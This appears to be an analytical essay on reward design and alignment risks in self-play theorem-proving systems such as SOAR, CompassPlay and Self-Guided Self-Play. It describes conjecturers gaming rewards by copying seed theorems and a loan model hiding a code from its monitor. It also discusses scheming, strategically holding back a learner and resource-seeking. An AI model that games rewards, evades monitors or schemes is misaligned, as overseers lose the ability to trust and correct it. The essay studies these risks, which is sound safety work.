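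SOAR's results suggest how much the apparent quality of training problems could differ from their usefulness. A language model judged that 55% of the problems written for a difficulty reward had correct answers, compared with about a third of SOAR's, yet the prover learned more from SOAR's. An overseer who had to pick the more useful set in advance might easily have chosen the wrong one. Rewarding the outcome left the conjecturer free to find problems that look bad but help the prover learn. It also left the loan model free to find a code that its monitor missed.

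Gradient alignment falls between the two. The cosine reward in *CompassPlay* is a forecast, so in that respect it meets MONA's condition. But MONA is meant to limit an agent to plans its overseer understands, and the cosine can be high for reasons no person understands. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by safety. The safest is an overseer's prediction of how they would finish the task themselves. The least safe comes from playing out the real trajectory, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The cosine is closest to the third, where the overseer delegates the forecast to a more powerful predictor and has to worry about what that predictor favours. SOAR's trial on a disposable copy belongs further down, among the approvals based on simulated outcomes.

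The Lean version of CompassPlay shows why delegation needs care. Before the experimenters added the novelty factor, 96% of the eligible statements in round 75 were near-copies of the theorem the conjecturer had started from. The forecast was accurate in the narrow sense that practice on a copy of a theorem does help the prover repeat that theorem's proof. The conjecturer exploited the forecast in one step, and MONA is not designed to stop one-step hacks.

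Unlike SOAR, CompassPlay keeps what the prover learns in every round. Early problems therefore affect the parameters that determine the cosines of later problems, so CompassPlay could also create an incentive to prepare the prover for easier rewards. The incentive would probably be hidden, because no problem gets credit for the cosines of later ones.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and its contrast between MONA and ordinary training, then adds learned approval signals. It examines how quickly MONA's protection weakens as approval comes to depend on achieved outcomes, a question the loan experiment raised. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

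### Goals that outlast the episode

One could object that the whole reply concerns what training reinforces, while the danger comes from what the trained system wants. Carlsmith asks whether models might develop goals that extend beyond the period training pressures them to care about. A conjecturer might acquire the goal of improving the prover, with no time limit. In almost every round of training, that goal would lead it to pose the same problems as the goal of improving the prover by the next test, so the two goals would rarely earn different rewards.

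A defender of the reply can answer that the two goals favour different behaviour whenever a sacrifice now would bring a later gain, and that training then penalises the open-ended one. This is true only of sacrifices that the conjecturer actually makes during training. If it never has or notices a chance to make one, the open-ended goal goes uncorrected and may affect its behaviour later, in a setting with more such chances. A model that understood its situation might also do what the reward requires to keep training from changing its goal. Carlsmith calls such models schemers. SOAR's conjecturer would struggle to scheme, because its prompt never changes and does not include the round, the promotion threshold or the prover's current score.

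Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that their method, MONA, removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt them. A "character" that developers have given the model may lead it to hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They also observe that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over longer stretches, as when a model trained to predict the next word writes a coherent paragraph. Any language model used as a conjecturer has already been trained to predict the next word before its first round of self-play.

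Carlsmith thinks the probability of beyond-episode goals depends on how long training episodes are and whether developers deliberately train for long tasks. A developer who extended SOAR's trial training from ten steps to many thousands would measure improvement with less noise but, on this view, would also change the risk of producing a conjecturer with long-term goals.

Carlsmith points out that models seeking reward only within the episode could still be misaligned and seek power. For example, if SOAR's conjecturer could obtain more processors for the trial training, or alter the test scores, its reward would rise within the quarter-hour episode, so limiting its goal to the episode would not remove the incentive to do either.

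### When the bound fails

Training does not teach a conjecturer to invest in later rounds if the trainer compares problems only with others from the same round and gives them no credit for anything that happens after the test. Several ordinary engineering decisions would change that.

One is to select among conjecturers. A developer who trains several and keeps the best is doing a slow version of population-based training, and the effect depends on how the developer measures "best". Sundaram and colleagues chose SOAR's learning rate, group size and promotion threshold by the prover's accuracy on the whole set of training problems, which penalises holding back. Choosing by the conjecturer's total reward would have favoured the sliver strategy. Choosing by its most recent reward would favour saving gains up, even if the trainer kept every improvement. If one conjecturer raises accuracy by 3,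 2 and then 1 points over three rounds and another by 1, 2 and then 3, their provers end up equally good, but the second conjecturer scores three times as high in the final round.

Whether the goal ends with the episode also depends on what the training rule compares each reward with. To save computation, a developer might have the conjecturer write one group of problems per round instead of four, and compare that group's reward with the average from earlier rounds. If the conjecturer had been holding back, the prover would have more left to learn, and the conjecturer's next problems would look good partly for that reason. This is the kind of correlation that misled Q-learning.

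Sharing parameters between the prover and the conjecturer would remove another safeguard. SOAR's promotions, like population-based training, copy the parameters of successful models, sometimes more than once in a run. In the original design, promotions select provers but not the conjecturer, which is the model that could hold back. If one model played both roles, each promotion would also select the model that wrote the next problems.

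The bound fails most completely when developers lengthen the episode on purpose. They might want a conjecturer that plans a whole course of study, sees the prover's results after each round and receives its reward at the end. If the trainer kept every improvement, the total reward would be a_T − a₀, so the conjecturer would have no reason to hold the prover back. It would have reason to accept poor early results if they led to a prover that learned faster later, which is the kind of investment Omohundro expected of self-improving systems. The episode would still end, but the conjecturer would have the whole course to make improvements that led to further ones.

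## Limits on computation and on the reward to be gained

According to the budget reply, a prover has little to gain by seeking more resources, because its computation is fixed and it can earn only so much reward. "Budget" covers three limits, and a system can face any one of them without the other two. Developers can limit the work on each problem, as with Minimo's 1,000 expansions per search or the eight attempts per theorem in Self-Guided Self-Play. They can also limit the computation for the whole training run. Finally, the reward itself may have a maximum, since a prover that already solves every reference problem can't raise its score by improving.

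### Limits that depend on the system

The reply depends on limits that the system can't change. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the training program fixes the number of attempts at eight per theorem, but the computation they use depends on what the prover writes. Bailey and colleagues therefore gave a negative reward to any attempt that filled more than 80% of the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. The penalty reached −1 for a full window. They also gave no reward to proofs containing "try", a Lean command that often got the prover stuck in infinite loops.

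These problems show that a cap on attempts can leave running time unlimited, and that developers may learn this only when a run goes wrong. They aren't evidence that the prover was seeking more computing time.

Developers sometimes deliberately make a system's computing budget depend on its performance. SOAR's trainer lengthens the trial training as the prover improves, and a company might well give more processors to whichever run is going best. A system that aimed at improvement would then have a reason to look promising.

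A small training budget can remove the reason to invest in improvement, as it did for the prover with 3 hours left. But when a budget stops a system from getting something it aims at, the system also has a reason to enlarge the budget, so the limit holds only if the system cannot do that.

### Efficiency under a fixed budget

A limit on attempts makes each attempt more valuable. If a prover has a 5% chance of proving a theorem at each independent attempt, its chance of at least one proof in eight attempts is

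1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Doubling the number of attempts would raise this probability to 0.56, and doubling the chance per attempt to 10% would raise it to 0.57. If the developers hold the number of attempts at eight, the prover can raise the probability only by getting better at finding proofs.

A fixed search budget therefore rewards efficiency, which is one of Omohundro's forms of self-improvement. It also rules out one way of using more resources, since the prover can't use more computation on a problem than the budget allows, but it doesn't limit how capable the prover can become. In current self-play, the developers want the prover to become more efficient, and the training algorithm makes it so without the prover planning the change.

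### More resources for a bounded goal

Bostrom argued that even a modest goal could lead a machine to gather resources without limit. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine much like Minsky's has the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It turns the Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. According to the encyclopedia entry *malignant ai failure mode*, Bostrom calls this kind of outcome "infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns much of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal.

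The machine gets no extra reward for settling the hypothesis twice. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of a plan is its probability of success. More computers raise that probability, so the machine prefers to have them even though its reward cannot exceed 1.

A theorem prover may still seek resources after it finds a proof, because it can use them to check the proof. Suppose the machine is 99% confident that its proof is sound, and each independent check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009. The next adds 0.0009, and the third 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and the machine has no better option, it keeps checking. Bostrom made the same point about a machine asked to make exactly 32 paperclips, which could keep testing whether it had made 32.

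The same reasoning applies to a prover that aims at 90% accuracy on its reference set. More computation could make the prover more likely to reach 90% and, after reaching it, more certain that it had.

One answer is for the goal to include a penalty for using resources. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the machine makes the first, which gains 0.009, and skips the second, which would gain only 0.0009. Bostrom allowed for this, since his argument assumes that extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. But the penalty has to cover the right resources. The length penalty in Self-Guided Self-Play discourages long proofs, but it would not penalize borrowing a second computer. Similarly, if developers penalized a system only for using processors on their own cluster, it could use processors elsewhere without penalty.

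Another answer is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. A machine that needs only a 95% chance of success could stop checking at 99%. Bostrom objected that an extreme plan also passes the 95% mark, so the rule still allows it. Satisficing removes the pressure towards the extreme plan, but the developers still need a reason to expect the machine to pick a modest one.

The answer that best fits current provers is that a model whose only output is a Lean proof cannot obtain resources. Bostrom accepted a weaker point, that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worth the effort. But this answer doesn't depend on the goal being bounded. The same inability would protect people equally well from a prover with an unlimited goal, and that protection would end for either prover once someone connected it to tools that could obtain computers.

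### How much progress there is to reward

The greatest possible reward depends on how the trainer measures progress. Suppose the trainer tests the prover on the same reference set after every round, keeps what it has learned, and rewards the change in accuracy. As in the earlier discussion of SOAR's promotions, the intermediate scores cancel when the trainer adds up the rewards:

total reward = final accuracy − initial accuracy

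Accuracy can't exceed 1, so

total reward ≤ 1 − initial accuracy

Under signed progress, which counts losses as negative, a prover that starts at 0.40 can gain at most 0.60 in total, however long it trains.

A trainer could instead reward only the gains, or the absolute size of every change. The table shows all three measures for a prover that learns something, forgets it and learns it again.

| Round | Accuracy | Signed progress | Gains only | Absolute change |
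|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | | | |
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A prover that climbed steadily from 0.40 to a perfect score would earn 0.60 under every measure. Under absolute change, the forgetful prover also earns 0.60 without ever solving more than 60% of the problems. Each further round of forgetting and relearning adds 0.40 under absolute change and 0.20 if only gains count, so those two totals have no limit. It adds nothing under signed progress.

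If absolute change is rewarded, problems that damage the prover earn a reward in the same round, so ordinary short-sighted training would reinforce a conjecturer for writing them. If only gains are rewarded, the damage earns nothing until the prover relearns what it lost. A conjecturer credited only for the current round would then have no incentive to cause damage, but it would not be penalized for it either.

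Even a prover that never changes can appear to make progress. Suppose it has an even chance of solving each of 64 reference problems every time the trainer tests it. Its measured accuracy will differ between successive tests by about 0.07 on average, purely by chance. Over 200 rounds, the absolute changes add up to about 14, and the gains alone to about 7. Under signed progress, the errors average out to zero.

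SOAR uses signed progress but discards almost all the trained copies, so the ceiling applies to each round and not to the whole run. CompassPlay uses a cosine in place of an inner product that estimates how much each training step lowers the loss on the reference solutions. If the prover took exactly those steps, and they were small enough for the estimates to hold, the inner products could not add up to more than the starting loss, because the loss can't fall below zero. The cosine removes that ceiling by dividing out the lengths of the gradients. It lies between −1 and 1 for each problem, so its total is limited only by the number of problems.

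### Which curricula use which measure

These measures are older than language-model provers. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) defined a teaching program's reward as the signed change in its student's scores. They noted that the intermediate scores cancel when these changes are added up, so maximizing the teacher's total reward also maximizes the student's final scores. But training a teacher on this reward would have required training a student from start to finish many times, and they wanted to do that only once, so they used simple rules to choose tasks.

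Their rules favored tasks where the student's score was changing fastest in either direction. If the student began to forget how to add short numbers while learning to add long ones, it got more practice with short numbers. In tests on adding nine-digit numbers, using the absolute value of the score's rate of change improved almost all the rules, and the rules that used it beat the best hand-designed curriculum.

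This is consistent with the table, where absolute change gives the highest reward for forgetting, because Matiisen and colleagues used the measure to choose the next task and no teacher learned from the total. When a score fell, the student practised that task and the score recovered. A conjecturer trained by reinforcement learning on the same number could learn to write problems that made scores fall.

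In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues compared two ways of measuring learning progress in the video game Minecraft, one counting only gains and the other counting absolute change. Their agent had to obtain whichever of 107 items it was asked for, and many items required others first. They kept a fast and a slow running average of its success rate on each item and used the difference between them as its learning progress. They counted an item as discovered if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time.

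The agent discovered 82 items when tasks were chosen by absolute change, 79 when only gains counted, and about 70 when tasks were chosen at random with the same exploration bonus. When only gains counted, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered many of its items.

Kanitscheider and colleagues explain how this happened. If the agent got slightly better at collecting saplings, which grow on the surface, the curriculum assigned saplings more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface and also got better at collecting other things there. Those gains led to still more practice on surface items, but the curriculum did not increase practice on underground items as the agent's skill with them faded. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the curriculum detected gains on underground items again, and the agent quickly recovered those skills.

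The cycles came from a fixed rule and tasks that tended to improve together. They weren't a strategy for collecting reward, because nobody had trained this curriculum to maximize total reward. The experiment shows that a learner can go through the cycle in the table without aiming to. Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so the comparison rests on one run per method, though the experimenters report little variation between runs.

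Rewarding absolute change can keep a learner practising a task it has already mastered, according to *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020). The measured progress on that task never quite reaches zero, while a harder task that the learner hasn't begun to solve shows none.

Recent systems differ in whether the direction of a student's change matters. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) trains a teacher by reinforcement learning to design environments for a student, such as mazes or terrain for a walking robot, within a strict limit on how many it can create. The teacher's reward, like SOAR's, is based on signed progress. It is the change in the student's performance, summed over a fixed set of test environments, minus a penalty for uneven progress. A curriculum by Chaudhary and Behera instead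 favors goals on which the student's confidence has varied most over time, whether it rose or fell.

The penalty used by Li and colleagues is an extra term that can disturb the cancellation. It is a multiple of the standard deviation of the changes divided by their average, so it becomes very large when the average is close to zero. Suppose there are two test environments and the multiplier is 0.1. If one score rises by 0.02 and the other falls by 0.01, the signed total is +0.01, but the penalty is about 0.42. If both scores fall by 0.1, the signed total is −0.2 and there is no penalty. The formula therefore gives a higher reward for an even loss than for a small, uneven gain. A teacher would need very fine control over its student to exploit this, but a student near its ceiling makes the small, uneven changes that the formula penalizes.

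### Replacing the reference set

The ceiling of 1 minus the initial accuracy applies to a single reference set. A developer who wants training to continue will replace the set once the prover has mastered it, because a mastered set no longer distinguishes useful problems from useless ones.

Suppose the prover's score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 on one set of theorems. The developer then introduces harder theorems, on which the score starts at 0.30 and again rises to 0.90. The rewards total 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, more than any single set could give. If every new set is hard enough to allow another gain of 0.60, ten more sets add 6.0. There are always harder theorems, so only the length of the run limits the total reward.

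This works because the trainer measures progress separately on each set. If it counted the drop from 0.90 to 0.30 as a loss, the scores would cancel as before and the total reward would again have a ceiling. However, the conjecturer would then lose 0.60 because the developer had chosen harder theorems, which would make little sense as a training signal.

Changing the reference set repeatedly also means that the system can earn more reward by starting each new set with a low score, which leaves more progress to reward. On a permanent set, a low initial score can raise the total only once. A conjecturer that could predict the next set might avoid teaching the prover anything relevant to it until the developer had recorded the starting score. Developers could prevent this by choosing all the sets in advance and testing the prover on them before training begins.

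### Where self-play levels off

Bailey and colleagues observe that nothing in principle bounds what a system can learn through self-play, yet systems built on language models tend to stop improving. One cause is a conjecturer that drifts into writing useless problems. To estimate where a run would level off, they fitted this curve to the share of target theorems the prover had solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

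C is the number of attempts generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start, C_mid is the value of C at which half of the eventual gain is reached, and B is the steepness of the curve. As C grows, the last term approaches A − R₀, so A is the level where the curve flattens out.

For the full system, A is the fitted limit of 67.1% given earlier, well below 100%. At that limit, nearly 1,100 of the 3,323 theorems would remain unsolved however long the prover ran. Some of these may be impossible to prove, because a program translated them into Lean and can make mistakes. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that another language model judged unprovable, but that model could have missed some.

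No one can observe a run of infinite length, so A is an extrapolation. Leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered A by only 1.6%, which suggests that the fit is fairly stable, but a curve of this shape has a plateau whatever the data.

The plateau also depends on how the prover trains. Bailey and colleagues tried a popular reinforcement learning method called CISPO, but the prover's attempts at a theorem soon became nearly identical, so it tended to solve a theorem every time or not at all. The conjecturer then got almost no reward to learn from, and the system levelled off at the same point as CISPO without invented problems. They instead chose a method that trained the prover only on problems it solved at most half the time. With this method, the prover's attempts stayed varied and the conjecturer kept learning.

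This only weakly supports the budget reply. A plateau limits what a system gains from one training method, and the engineers raised it by changing the method. A system that could only submit proofs would stay at the plateau, but one that could alter its own training might get past it as the engineers did.

### When the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially

To prove that self-play can spread through their network of theorems at an exponential rate, without a plateau, Chen and Li assume that:

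1. The trainer has a supply of starting theorems with known proofs.
2. Given enough examples with known proofs, training produces a prover that succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of theorems like the examples.
3. For every prover of the relevant kind, success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. A program can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The network is infinite, each theorem has a finite number of neighbours, and every finite cluster has enough links leading out of it.

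The second and third assumptions allow the loop to continue. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability p, it succeeds on each neighbour with probability at least p/2. It can therefore find proofs of the neighbours by trying repeatedly, and then train on those proofs.

The fifth assumption determines how fast the number grows. Suppose that at least a fraction 1/κ of the link ends in any finite cluster belong to links that leave it. In the simplest version, where the conjecturer moves to a random neighbour, the guaranteed number of theorems is multiplied in every round by

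((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

This is more than 1 only if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). In a network where every theorem has four neighbours and the paths never rejoin, at least half of the link ends in any finite cluster belong to links that lead out of it, so κ = 2 and ε must be below 0.125. With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee grows by about 18% a round, or roughly fivefold in ten rounds. If κ were 10, training would have to fail on less than 0.5% of the examples, and the guarantee would grow by at most about 1% a round.

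Nobody knows whether real mathematics is connected in the way the fifth assumption requires. An endless chain of theorems does not meet the requirement, because a stretch of a thousand theorems has only two links leading out. Chen and Li illustrate their third and fourth assumptions with problems that ask for an unknown exponent, and they link two problems when the exponents differ by 1. Those problems form a closed loop, which has neither the infinite size nor the outward links that the fifth assumption requires.

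The second assumption, which is just as demanding, is that the number of examples needed depends on the type of prover and the accuracy wanted, but not on how much the prover already has to know. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, and at some point it may be unable to learn new theorems without losing old ones. The proof assumes this doesn't happen, so the theorem can't show that a 7-billion-parameter model would avoid a plateau.

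Even under these assumptions, the loop needs a growing amount of computation. Each round discards up to a share ε of the candidate theorems because the prover fails on them too often. In the worst case, the number of starting theorems needed to supply round t grows in proportion to

(1 / (1 − ε))ᵗ

With ε = 0.05, that is 13 times as many after 50 rounds and about 28,000 times as many after 200. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a plateau for a system with a fixed training budget.

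The number of proved theorems also differs from accuracy on a reference set. In one of Chen and Li's illustrations, two provers have each proved six theorems. One prover's theorems lie in one cluster, while the other's have neighbours in two, so the second prover is one step away from many more theorems. A conjecturer rewarded for every newly proved theorem would receive the same reward for both provers, and under the theorem's assumptions its reward would have no upper limit. A reward for signed progress on a fixed reference set could not exceed 1 minus the initial accuracy, however many other theorems the prover learned to prove.

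## What the proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

According to the checker reply, a system whose every reward depends on an accepted proof can't gain by deceiving anyone or by doing anything except mathematics, because an argument that merely sounds convincing gets no reward.

The LessWrong post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a set-up that relies on a checker in this way even with an AI system that nobody trusts. The system's output goes only to a theorem checker, which reports a single bit, for whether it received a correct proof, and discards the proof. The system would then have almost no way to manipulate its operators. The post extends the idea to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if it is given the right evidence.

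Self-play gives the system much more influence over which proofs are checked and what the next version of the prover learns. The conjecturer writes many of the statements, and the trainer keeps the proofs and trains the prover on them. Each verdict from the checker is still as reliable as before.

### What an accepted proof establishes

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. When Lean accepts a proof, it has confirmed that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The manual describes stricter checks for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. For the strictest check, a person writes the statement in a trusted environment and a tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes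 exactly that statement, though the person could still have written the wrong one.

Nobody does this for a conjecturer's statements. Suppose it writes "if x and y are integers and x² + y² = 3, then x is prime". The statement is true because no two integers have squares that add up to 3, so there is no case in which it could fail. If the prover proves it this way in 2 of 8 attempts, the statement earns a difficulty reward of 0.75. Lean correctly accepts the proof, even though it has nothing to do with prime numbers.

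*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) argues that the published scores of leading provers have a similar problem, because they do not separate whether a proof is faithful, whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. Checkers and the software around them have also had exploitable faults, and *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report of a trained prover exploiting one in Lean.

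Even with a flawless checker, a developer would need other evidence to answer most questions about a self-play curriculum.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does this proof establish this statement? | The proof checker |
| Is the statement worth proving? | A mathematician's judgement, or a model trained to imitate it |
| Does training on it help the prover? | Training a copy of the prover and testing it |
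| Is the improvement general? | Testing the copy on problems unlike those used for the reward |
| Did the improvement come about in the intended way? | Reading the conjectures and proofs, and running controls |

### Copying the seed theorem

In *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiments, every conjecture that earned an alignment reward had a proof that Lean accepted. But with the plain cosine reward, 96% of the eligible conjectures in round 75 were near-copies of the seed, the proved theorem in the conjecturer's prompt.

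The reward made copying the best strategy. It compares g, the prover's gradient on the new statement's proof, with h, its gradient on the seed's proof, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two are the same:

cos(h, h) = ⟨h, h⟩ / (|h| |h|) = |h|² / |h|² = 1

If the conjecturer repeats the seed under another name and the prover finds nearly the same proof, g is almost identical to h and the reward is close to 1. A new statement usually needs different proof steps, so its gradient points in a somewhat different direction and the reward is lower, however much the prover might learn from it.

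The difficulty filter did not prevent this. It excluded statements that the prover proved in every attempt, but the prover could still sometimes fail to prove a seed it had proved once, and a copy of such a seed was eligible.

The novelty factor that the experimenters added is 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both statements, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose the seed has 20 distinct tokens. A copy that renames two variables shares 18 of them and adds 2 new ones, so J = 18/22, or about 0.82. A new statement that shares 8 and adds 12 has J = 8/32 = 0.25. If the cosines are 0.98 for the copy and 0.40 for the new statement, the rewards are

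copy: 0.98 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.18
new statement: 0.40 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.30

The copy scores much higher than the new statement on cosine alone, but lower on the combined reward. An exact copy has J = 1 and receives no reward.

To see how much copying remained, the experimenters standardised the names of theorems and variables, then compared each conjecture with its seed. They counted identical pairs as pure renamings and pairs with J of at least 0.9 as near-copies. The table gives results for round 39 or 40. The last column shows how many more target theorems each method had solved than the difficulty reward, averaged over rounds 15 to 115.

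| Reward | Pure renamings | Near-copies | Extra theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 77.5% | 92.2% | +3.1 |
| Cosine × novelty | 1.0% | 4.5% | +13.6 |
| Novelty alone | Not reported | Not reported | −7.9 |
| Difficulty | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0 |

Rewarding novelty alone also stopped the copying, but the prover solved fewer theorems than it did with the difficulty reward. The cosine therefore seems to have helped once the conjecturer could no longer earn it by copying. But these differences are small compared with the roughly 2,000 theorems solved in a full run, and the experimenters ran each method only once.

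Copying did surprisingly little harm. With the plain cosine, 71% of the eligible conjectures in round 115 were still copies, yet the prover performed about as well as the one trained under the difficulty reward. This prover also attempted every unsolved target theorem in every round, so it did not depend entirely on the conjecturer for practice.

The novelty factor compares only the wording of statements. A conjecturer could restate x = y as x − y = 0, and neither the factor nor the audit would detect that the two are the same claim. The low rate of renaming shows that the conjecturer had largely stopped making the simplest kind of copy, but its statements may still have contained no new mathematics.

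The coding version of CompassPlay had no novelty factor. Its conjecturer never saw the 32 reference problems, so it couldn't copy them. Hiding the reference set also matters for a reward based on measured gain, because a conjecturer that could see those problems might set them as exercises. The prover's score on them would then rise even if it had learned nothing that helped with other problems.

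### Provable statements that teach little

Under a difficulty reward, copying a seed statement earns little reward because the prover can often prove it again, but the conjecturer can still drift away from the target theorems. This happened in Self-Guided Self-Play when Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the model that scores statements for relevance and clarity. After about 4 million generated attempts, the conjecturer began to produce many more statements that the prover could sometimes prove. Conclusions made of claims joined by "or" came to dominate its output, though they appear in fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of theirs.

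One target theorem concerned the side lengths of a triangle. By round 195, the conjecturer trained with the guide generated a related problem that assumed an order for the lengths, which the prover would need to do when splitting the original problem into cases. The conjecturer trained without the guide generated a convoluted list of alternatives.

The logic of "or" may explain why such statements scored well. Suppose each claim the conjecturer comes up with has a 30% chance of being true. A single claim is usually false, so the prover can't prove it and the conjecturer earns nothing. But "A or B or C or D or E" is true if any one of the five is true. If the claims are independent, the probability of that is

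1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The prover still has to find a true claim among the five and prove it, so many of its attempts will fail. The difficulty reward is highest for provable statements with a low solve rate, such as this one.

Without the guide, the prover had more provable statements to train on but solved fewer of the target theorems. Lean checked the proofs correctly, but the number of proofs was a poor measure of how much the practice helped.

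The guide made judgements that the checker could not, and much of that judgement came from people. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the invented problems, and told the guide to mark down problems with the faults they found. Their final rubric was simple and favoured related statements with a short conclusion and no redundant assumptions.

For the last 300 target theorems that the prover solved, more of the statements invented for each theorem became suitable for training as the prover got closer to solving it. This would happen if those statements were useful stepping stones, but also if the prover were simply getting better at that kind of problem, since it would then be able to prove simpler variants of the theorem first.

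Chen and Li propose measuring the variety of what a prover knows by counting the theorems within a set number of steps of one it can prove. A checker can't measure how closely two theorems are related, so Chen and Li would train a separate model to estimate it.

### Keeping invalid problems out of training

A checker can also determine which invented problems enter the training data. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) call this data gating in *Survive or Collapse* and distinguish it from grounding the reward, which means scoring attempts at those problems against the true answer. Lean does both in self-play theorem proving, so the proving experiments can't show which one matters more.

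Pu and colleagues separated the gate from the reward in a loop where one 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. The gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The grounded reward compared each prediction with the program's actual output. The alternative reward was based on agreement. The model made 16 predictions for each program, and the reward for each prediction was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. If 12 predictions were "7" and 4 were "9", the reward was 0.75 for each "7" and 0.25 for each "9", even if the correct answer was 9.

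The proposing role received a higher reward for programs with a low solve rate. In some runs, the trainer calculated that rate using the program's actual output, and in others it used the output the proposing role had claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where an expression always gives the same result. The table shows the accuracy of the predictions after training.

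| Gate | Proposing reward based on | Solving reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Actual output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Actual output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
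| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |

In Python, removing the gate led to collapse whichever reward was used. When the model was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. When it was rewarded for matching the actual output, the training data filled up with programs whose output varied between runs. A program that prints an unordered set of words may list them in a different order each time, so even a careful prediction can be marked wrong.

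The small language had no such programs. Without the gate, models rewarded for matching the actual output stayed close to their original accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. The finding that no reward prevents collapse therefore applies to the Python task but not to every task.

A partly open gate could also cause a collapse. Pu and colleagues varied the share of failed programs that the gate let through, using rewards based on agreement and claimed outputs. Letting through 5% hardly changed the final accuracy, although the agreement reward was already drifting away from correctness on the training problems. Accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20%, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%.

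Accurate information in one part of the loop could even speed up the collapse. Without a gate, a model rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the reward for proposing used actual outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues explain that the actual outputs encouraged clean, well-structured programs, which made it easier for the predictions to converge.

Lean is much closer to the small language than to Python, because checking the same proof again should give the same verdict. Lean also keeps invalid proofs out of the training data. These results partly support the checker reply, since a reliable checker seems to prevent training from reinforcing a prover's mistakes.

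But checking that a problem is valid doesn't ensure that it's useful. Copies of a seed theorem and long strings of alternatives would both pass. Even with the strict validity check, the Python runs eventually stopped improving, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposed programs qualified for the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty requirement, since the model had run out of new problems at the right level.

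### Reward gaming within mathematics

In all these experiments, the conjecturer gained reward through the problems it wrote. None of the papers reports a conjecturer that tried to obtain more processors, tamper with the checker or prolong its training. On one reading, the checker reply predicts this result. The system found an easy way to score well and wasted practice as a result.

The conjecturers had little opportunity to do anything else, though, because they only produced text for the training program to process. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a system with wider access would do, and some agents that could act on a computer have acted outside the bounds of their tests.

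The copying also counts against premise 2 in this case. A conjecturer that aimed to improve the prover would have had reason not to fill the prover's practice with theorems it had already proved. Training seems instead to have reinforced whatever scored well.

On a less reassuring reading, the same experiments show that a sound checker doesn't make the curriculum's objective sound. The system earned its reward "only through mathematics", but repeating a known theorem also counts as mathematics. The checker also determines only part of the conjecturer's reward. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a language model supplies the guide score, so a conjecturer could in principle raise its reward by making a useless statement look relevant. Bailey and colleagues saw no sign of this. The guide scores started high and stayed high, while the statements remained similar in length and form to the target theorems.

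### Checking the effect of the practice

The best evidence for the checker reply comes from SOAR, which rewards the conjecturer for the prover's measured gain on hard problems with trusted answers and doesn't check the exercises themselves. When Sundaram and colleagues gave problems from different SOAR conjecturers to fresh copies of the prover, the copies learned at similar rates. Conjecturers rewarded for difficulty, a proxy for learning, were less dependable. Their problems were less varied, and one conjecturer in three taught the provers little or nothing. Untrained conjecturers could write problems as useful as SOAR's, but did so less reliably.

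In CompassPlay's Lean runs, Lean verified every proof, but the conjecturer still learned to copy. In SOAR, most of the answers supplied with the exercises were wrong, yet the conjecturer learned to write useful practice because the prover was reliably tested afterwards on problems the conjecturer had not written and could not see.

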